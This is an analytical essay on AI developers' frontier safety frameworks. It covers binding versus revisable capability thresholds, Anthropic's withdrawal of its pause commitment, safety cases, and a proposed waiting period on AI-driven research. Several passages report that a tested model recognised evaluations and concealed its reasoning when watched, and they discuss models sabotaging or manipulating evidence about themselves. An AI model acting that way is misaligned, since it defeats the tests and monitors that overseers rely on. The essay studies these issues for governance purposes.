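| August 2026 | Anthropic pauses risky evaluations and training environments | Incident | Yes |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | Incident | Yes |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Judgement | Yes |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays pretraining and pauses releases | Judgement | Yes |

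Predefined indicators triggered five of the 11 responses, incidents three and judgement three. The count excludes Anthropic's statement that it had met its research threshold because the company announced no new measure with it. Of the seven responses that stopped or delayed something, only the one for Astra was triggered by a capability threshold, and it stopped only part of the work.

This difference is partly by design. ASL-3 and High require safeguards, and a developer that has them ready can release its model on time. A release without a pause therefore does not mean that the trigger failed. When developers did stop work, it was mainly over escapes and misbehaviour, for which their frameworks had few or no thresholds.

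The proportions mean little because they would change if OpenAI's August pause and its delayed training run were counted separately, or if the Astra restrictions were classified as a response to the July attack. The table also leaves out every model that developers tested without reaching a threshold, so it cannot show how often tested models reach one. It also omits responses that companies did not disclose. Google's break-ins were not made public for four months, and a developer that quietly tightened its security after a worrying test result might never have a reason to mention it.

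## Should crossing a threshold bind the developer?

When a model crosses a threshold, its developer can either carry out the response it published or make a new decision based on everything it now knows. A binding rule requires the first. Anthropic has tried both approaches. In 2023, it became the first company to publish a framework of this kind, which included a commitment to pause if its protections were not ready. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026.

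### Why decide in advance?

A developer that sets its rule early does so before it has a finished model to sell. By launch week a delay costs money, and people who stand to lose money often find reasons why a rule does not apply. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The example also exposes a weakness in the argument, because Boeing was already subject to binding safety rules and they did not prevent the crashes. Regulators relied on the company for much of their information.

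Outsiders can also check a fixed rule more easily. If a framework requires a pause at a score of 60% and a model scores 63%, anyone who knows the score can tell whether the developer complied. If the framework relies on a judgement about overall risk, an outsider can only disagree with it. The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI was based on a specific requirement in the framework, and OpenAI could contest it only because the wording was ambiguous.

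The other argument is that a company that will not stop today might agree to stop at a stated point if its competitors do the same. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a mathematical model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute of a race between two players. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, how bad losing control would be, and how sure the players are that there is a prize. In one version, both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. A shared threshold helps in that case if both sides can check it. It helps much less if both want to race, or if the player behind would speed up while the leader waits.

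Campos and colleagues want the rule to bind even when following it hurts the developer, so they require a developer to stop if its protections fall short. Without this requirement, a developer could keep missing its own safety targets. But a mandatory stop depends on an accurate threshold, and expert estimates of the added harm can differ tenfold. If the estimate is ten times too high, the rule will halt a fairly harmless model.

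Karnofsky made the best-known case for if-then commitments, but he did not expect the early ones to last. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compares them to a "minimum viable product", the rough first version that a software company releases to learn what is wrong with it. He thinks research alone could take decades to bring AI risk management to maturity, so companies should publish imperfect commitments now and keep revising them. In his view, critics should worry less about the commitments' lack of rigour than about how often companies revise them and whether they eventually settle the open questions.

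This is sensible advice for a new field, but a developer that can revise its rule at any time is bound only until the next revision. Anthropic amended its security standard eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4. A developer could let stricter rules take effect immediately and weaker ones only after, say, six months. It could still loosen a threshold that proved too strict, but not in time for a model it was about to release.

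### Anthropic's reasons for withdrawing the pause

Karnofsky later led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which removed the pause commitment. One reason for the rewrite was that thresholds had proved ambiguous, and Anthropic could not yet say in much detail which tests or protections they required. That is a good reason not to attach a drastic response to an unclear test, but a weaker reason to drop binding responses altogether, because a developer can bind itself to something easy to carry out when a result is unclear, such as a written report or an outside review.

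Anthropic puts more weight on a *collective action problem*, in which everyone would be better off if all developers were careful, but each developer loses by being careful alone. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

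Whether a pause by one company makes the world safer depends on how its rivals respond. Suppose a careful developer adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe and a careless rival adds three, for a total of about 4%. If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to 3%. Stopping increases the danger only if the rival's share then rises above four points, for example because nobody is left to develop safeguards that the rival would copy. So to argue that pausing would increase the danger, Anthropic has to claim that its presence lowers its competitors' risk by more than it adds itself, which is a stronger claim than being safer than they are.

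Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also concedes that a leading position speeds up the whole field. The recruiting story is plausible, but it comes from Anthropic's own chief executive and doesn't show how large either effect is.

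A temporary pause also sets a developer back less than leaving the race. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding Claude Mythos back from February to June 2026. Yet in September, Karpf (2026), who is no admirer of the company, described it in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* as winning the AI race. A company can evidently survive a four-month delay in releasing a model. A halt in development would be harder to recover from, since Anthropic could keep working while it held Mythos back.

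People who think AI might kill everyone disagree about this too. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes what he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarises Alexander's argument as being that a global pause probably won't happen, and that without one the world will be better off with careful people still inside the leading companies. Mowshowitz replies that anyone building something so dangerous needs a very good reason not to stop. The two mostly agree on what governments should do, but disagree about how much good the careful people can do if the race continues.

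### The incentive not to declare a crossing

A heavy penalty for crossing a threshold gives a developer a reason to conclude that it hasn't crossed it. GovAI lists this among Anthropic's justifications for the rewrite. The argument is that crossing higher thresholds could lead to very costly protections or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed them, and the public could get a misleading picture of the risk.

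A small calculation shows when the incentive wins. Let *C* be what the response costs the developer, *q* the chance that others discover a wrongly denied crossing, and *F* what the discovery would cost in fines, customers and reputation. A developer that cares only about money declares the crossing if

*C* < *q* × *F*

If the chance of discovery *q* is 10% and the penalty *F* is $2 billion, the developer expects to lose $200 million by hiding a crossing, so it will declare one only if the required response costs less than that. It will declare a crossing that requires a $5 million report, but not one that requires a $1 billion pause unless *q* exceeds 50%. An ambiguous threshold makes *q* small because nobody can prove that the developer was wrong.

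Anthropic addressed this by lowering *C*, and its record roughly fits the formula. In February 2026, when crossing the research threshold still required an "affirmative case" for safety, it denied having crossed it. It declared that it had crossed it in November, when the main consequence was a set of projects already under way. One company's record is weak evidence, though, and its models had improved a lot between the two statements. Anthropic also made the November statement in a share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so *F* was higher.

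If declaring that a threshold has been crossed has lighter consequences, the developer has less reason to hide it, but the declaration also achieves less. The alternative is to raise *q* and *F* by giving outside assessors access to the evidence and letting someone other than the developer decide. A rule could then keep its heavy consequences without relying on the developer to report against its own interest. Version 3.0 moves only a little in this direction, since it requires outside review of a risk report only under narrow conditions.

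### What replaced the pause

Anthropic now publishes a *Risk Report* every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's public models and any internal models that could pose significant additional risks, including those it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic has to explain in the report how the models' abilities, the threats and the protections relate to each other, and why it thinks the benefits of continuing justify the risks. So the company can publicly conclude that the industry's overall risk is too high and still continue.

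A second document, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls them public goals against which it will grade itself, "not hard commitments". It says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it missed the goal. It also promises to try hard to match a competitor's protections if there is strong evidence that they work better and if they cost about the same.

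Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong future protections and could weaken them if competitors fell short. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The protections it already had remain in place.

GovAI published a mixed assessment by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, whose first reaction was rather negative. They think dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Because a pause would have been costly, it would have been a believable signal of danger and might have moved governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then defends deployment will not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without offering the same transparency.

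Williams and Freund became more positive on closer reading. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it on paper and used an exception when needed, which would have rewarded the company for arguing that its model added little risk. They prefer that it dropped the promise openly and published more. They especially value the reports on internal models and on the reasons for going ahead, which no other frontier company publishes in a structured way. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund suggest modest promises it could have made unconditionally, such as a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap's safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level.

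### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had protections that kept the risk acceptable, and many readers took this as binding. Critics said the company had let people rely on the commitment and then withdrawn it when it became inconvenient.

In Anthropic's defence, the policy had always contained an exception. The first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was moving so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in October 2024, extended the exception to cases where any competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If Anthropic used the exception, it would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. Karnofsky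 had recommended escape clauses of this kind in his primer on if-then commitments.

But the exception was in a footnote, and GovAI faults Anthropic for failing to correct the impression that the commitment was firm. Anthropic also did not invoke the exception. By its own account, the situation the exception was meant for had not arisen, so it removed the commitment in anticipation. Even those who think the new policy is more honest therefore have some reason to say Anthropic broke a promise. Removing the commitment also makes the Roadmap harder to trust, because Anthropic might revise that too.

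Like Anthropic, OpenAI left itself an exception. Luisa Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* cites the company's 2025 framework, which says OpenAI might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such clauses protect a careful company from being undercut, but they make each company's promise depend on the others keeping theirs. If each of five companies has an independent 80% chance of keeping its safeguards, and any one defection releases the rest, the chance that all five keep them is only about a third.

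If companies cannot bind themselves, governments can bind all of them at once. Williams and Freund argued in early 2026 that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. In September, he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his warning that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

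### Would a safety case work better?

Under a capability threshold, a developer may continue until a test gives it a reason to stop. Requiring a safety case reverses the burden of proof, so the developer may continue only if it can argue that doing so is safe. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would move towards this requirement for frontier training runs that use reinforcement learning.

The difference between a threshold and a binding safety case matters most when the evidence is poor. Rodriguez reports that the outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether GPT-6 Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. A threshold can allow such a release, because nobody has shown that the model crossed it. A binding safety case would have required OpenAI to find better evidence or wait.

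Safety cases still rely on indicators, however. Under Anthropic's recommendations for models that might commit sabotage, a safety case can at first be simple and rest mainly on the model's limited abilities. As those abilities grow, Anthropic expects a developer to combine several kinds of evidence: tests showing that the model cannot do irreversible damage unnoticed, signs that it has no tendency to deceive, restrictions on what it can reach, and monitoring of what it does. Most of these are measurements, and each can mislead for the same reasons as any single indicator.

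Combining checks helps if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. It runs three checks, each of which a safe model always passes and a dangerous model passes a third of the time. If the checks are independent, a model that passes all three has only about a 0.9% chance of being dangerous. But if one in ten dangerous models recognises and passes every check, that chance rises to about 3.2%, and adding more checks with the same weakness can't bring it below 2.4%.

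Astra's tests suggest that this difficulty is real. Rodriguez says that the model could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The first behaviour weakens behavioural tests and the second weakens monitoring of reasoning, so two parts of a safety case could fail together. Anthropic adds that, for highly capable systems, AI may do much of the research behind the risk assessment, so reviewers would have to consider whether a model had manipulated the evidence about itself.

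Someone also has to decide when the argument is good enough. If the limit is 1%, the model in the example passes if its checks are independent but fails once their shared weakness is counted. The threshold now applies to the strength of an argument instead of a test score, which covers more of the system but is harder for outsiders to check. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has a similar worry about mandatory risk reports. He values the reports that companies have published voluntarily, but doubts that a law could specify them in a way that a reluctant company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic already has one framework for California's law and treats a separate one, its own policy, as the real one.

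A developer can combine a simple threshold with a safety case. When a model crosses the threshold, the developer must present a safety case, which determines what the developer may do next. The developer then has less choice about when to examine its own model, and the threshold no longer has to capture every danger.

### Waiting without measuring the danger

Some responses need no estimate of how dangerous a model is. In November 2026, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants a law that would set the wait at 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers and let an agency extend it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* adds that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait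 over time.

Amodei compares the 14-day wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which each AI model helps build a better one. It gives people time to study each model before it helps build the next. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, so 14 days is about enough for one outside evaluation.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers the 14-day wait absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that six more generations of models would take Anthropic past the point where it could still stop its AI. Six 14-day waits would delay that point by at most 84 days, even if no progress happened during them. He also objects that Anthropic will wait longer only if its competitors have to. He argues that a company that may be on course to destroy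 the world should delay or avoid that outcome whatever others do.

His figure is generous to Anthropic, because research continues during the wait with the previous model. If the new model would make research *r* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *w* days costs

*w* × (1 − 1/*r*)

days of progress. A 60-day wait costs 30 days if the new model would double the pace, but only 10 if it would make research 1.2 times as fast. Two more detailed estimates use simulations of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One comes from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and the other from Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

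| What the wait delays | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for 60 days |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they rely on the same group's modelling, so they are not independent. Lifland's is the middle of a very wide range. Even so, the estimates make Häggström's objection hard to dismiss on Amodei's own terms. In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but by these estimates even his proposed law would provide less than half a year.

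Lifland nevertheless welcomes the 14-day wait, partly because it gives the company practice at slowing down. He estimates that repeating the wait for every new model during the period of rapid progress would do more than Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining, which he thinks postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Research continues during the pretraining delay, whereas the wait acts directly on the loop that speeds research up.

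The rule needs only a little measurement. Somebody has to decide whether a model "advances the frontier" or has "significantly greater capabilities". Lifland's estimate for the longer wait assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. If it applied only to large ones, a developer could improve its model in small steps and never have to wait. Somebody also has to separate safety research from capability research, although work on making a model follow instructions can serve both. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic draws this line itself and has not said that anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of them.

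Outsiders also cannot observe compliance from a distance. The New Indian Express contrasts a speed limit on self-improvement with the arms treaties that Amodei cites as a model, under which satellites could count missiles. A data centre training a successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators working inside the company could examine the records, but Mowshowitz reports that companies have so far not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

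Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power companies may use for AI research. Computing power is easier to measure than capability, and a cap applies all the time instead of for a few weeks after each model. A cap would still require inspectors to distinguish research from ordinary use, and it would restrict harmless research too.

### Would such a law favour incumbents?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, thinks rules like these would let the leading companies keep new competitors out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his argument that companies with large legal teams would write the rules, and that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could switch it off. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic, which had just sold shares in an $81 billion offering, can afford government tests, resident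 evaluators and a long wait, while a challenger would face the same costs with a fraction of the money.

The objection is stronger against the tests and evaluators than against the waiting period. Testing has fixed costs, which are harder for a small company to afford. Amodei's law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt, but a challenger would have to start paying these costs just as it became a serious competitor. The waiting period could instead help challengers. If it applied only to models more capable than any already in use, it would delay the leader but not a company catching up.

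Anthropic's lobbying gives critics another reason for suspicion. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that the company had been promoting to Congress in October. It would have let the government ask a judge to halt a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state AI safety rules, although Anthropic soon said it would change that part. Amodei's essay the following month went much further, calling for the government to be able to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, and for states to remain free to set stricter rules in most areas.

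Anthropic has thus returned to supporting binding thresholds, provided that they bind its competitors too. This answers its complaint about acting alone and takes the decision away from the company with the most to lose from it, but it doesn't make the thresholds less ambiguous. Lifland supports the power to block models but thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable given the current science. LawAI, a legal research institute, defends thresholds in law even though any exact line is somewhat arbitrary, like setting a speed limit at 65 miles an hour rather than 66. A speed limit is easier to apply, though, because drivers and police can both measure speed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's own proposal for regulation specified how federal law should override state law in far more detail than how anyone would define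 or measure the thresholds.
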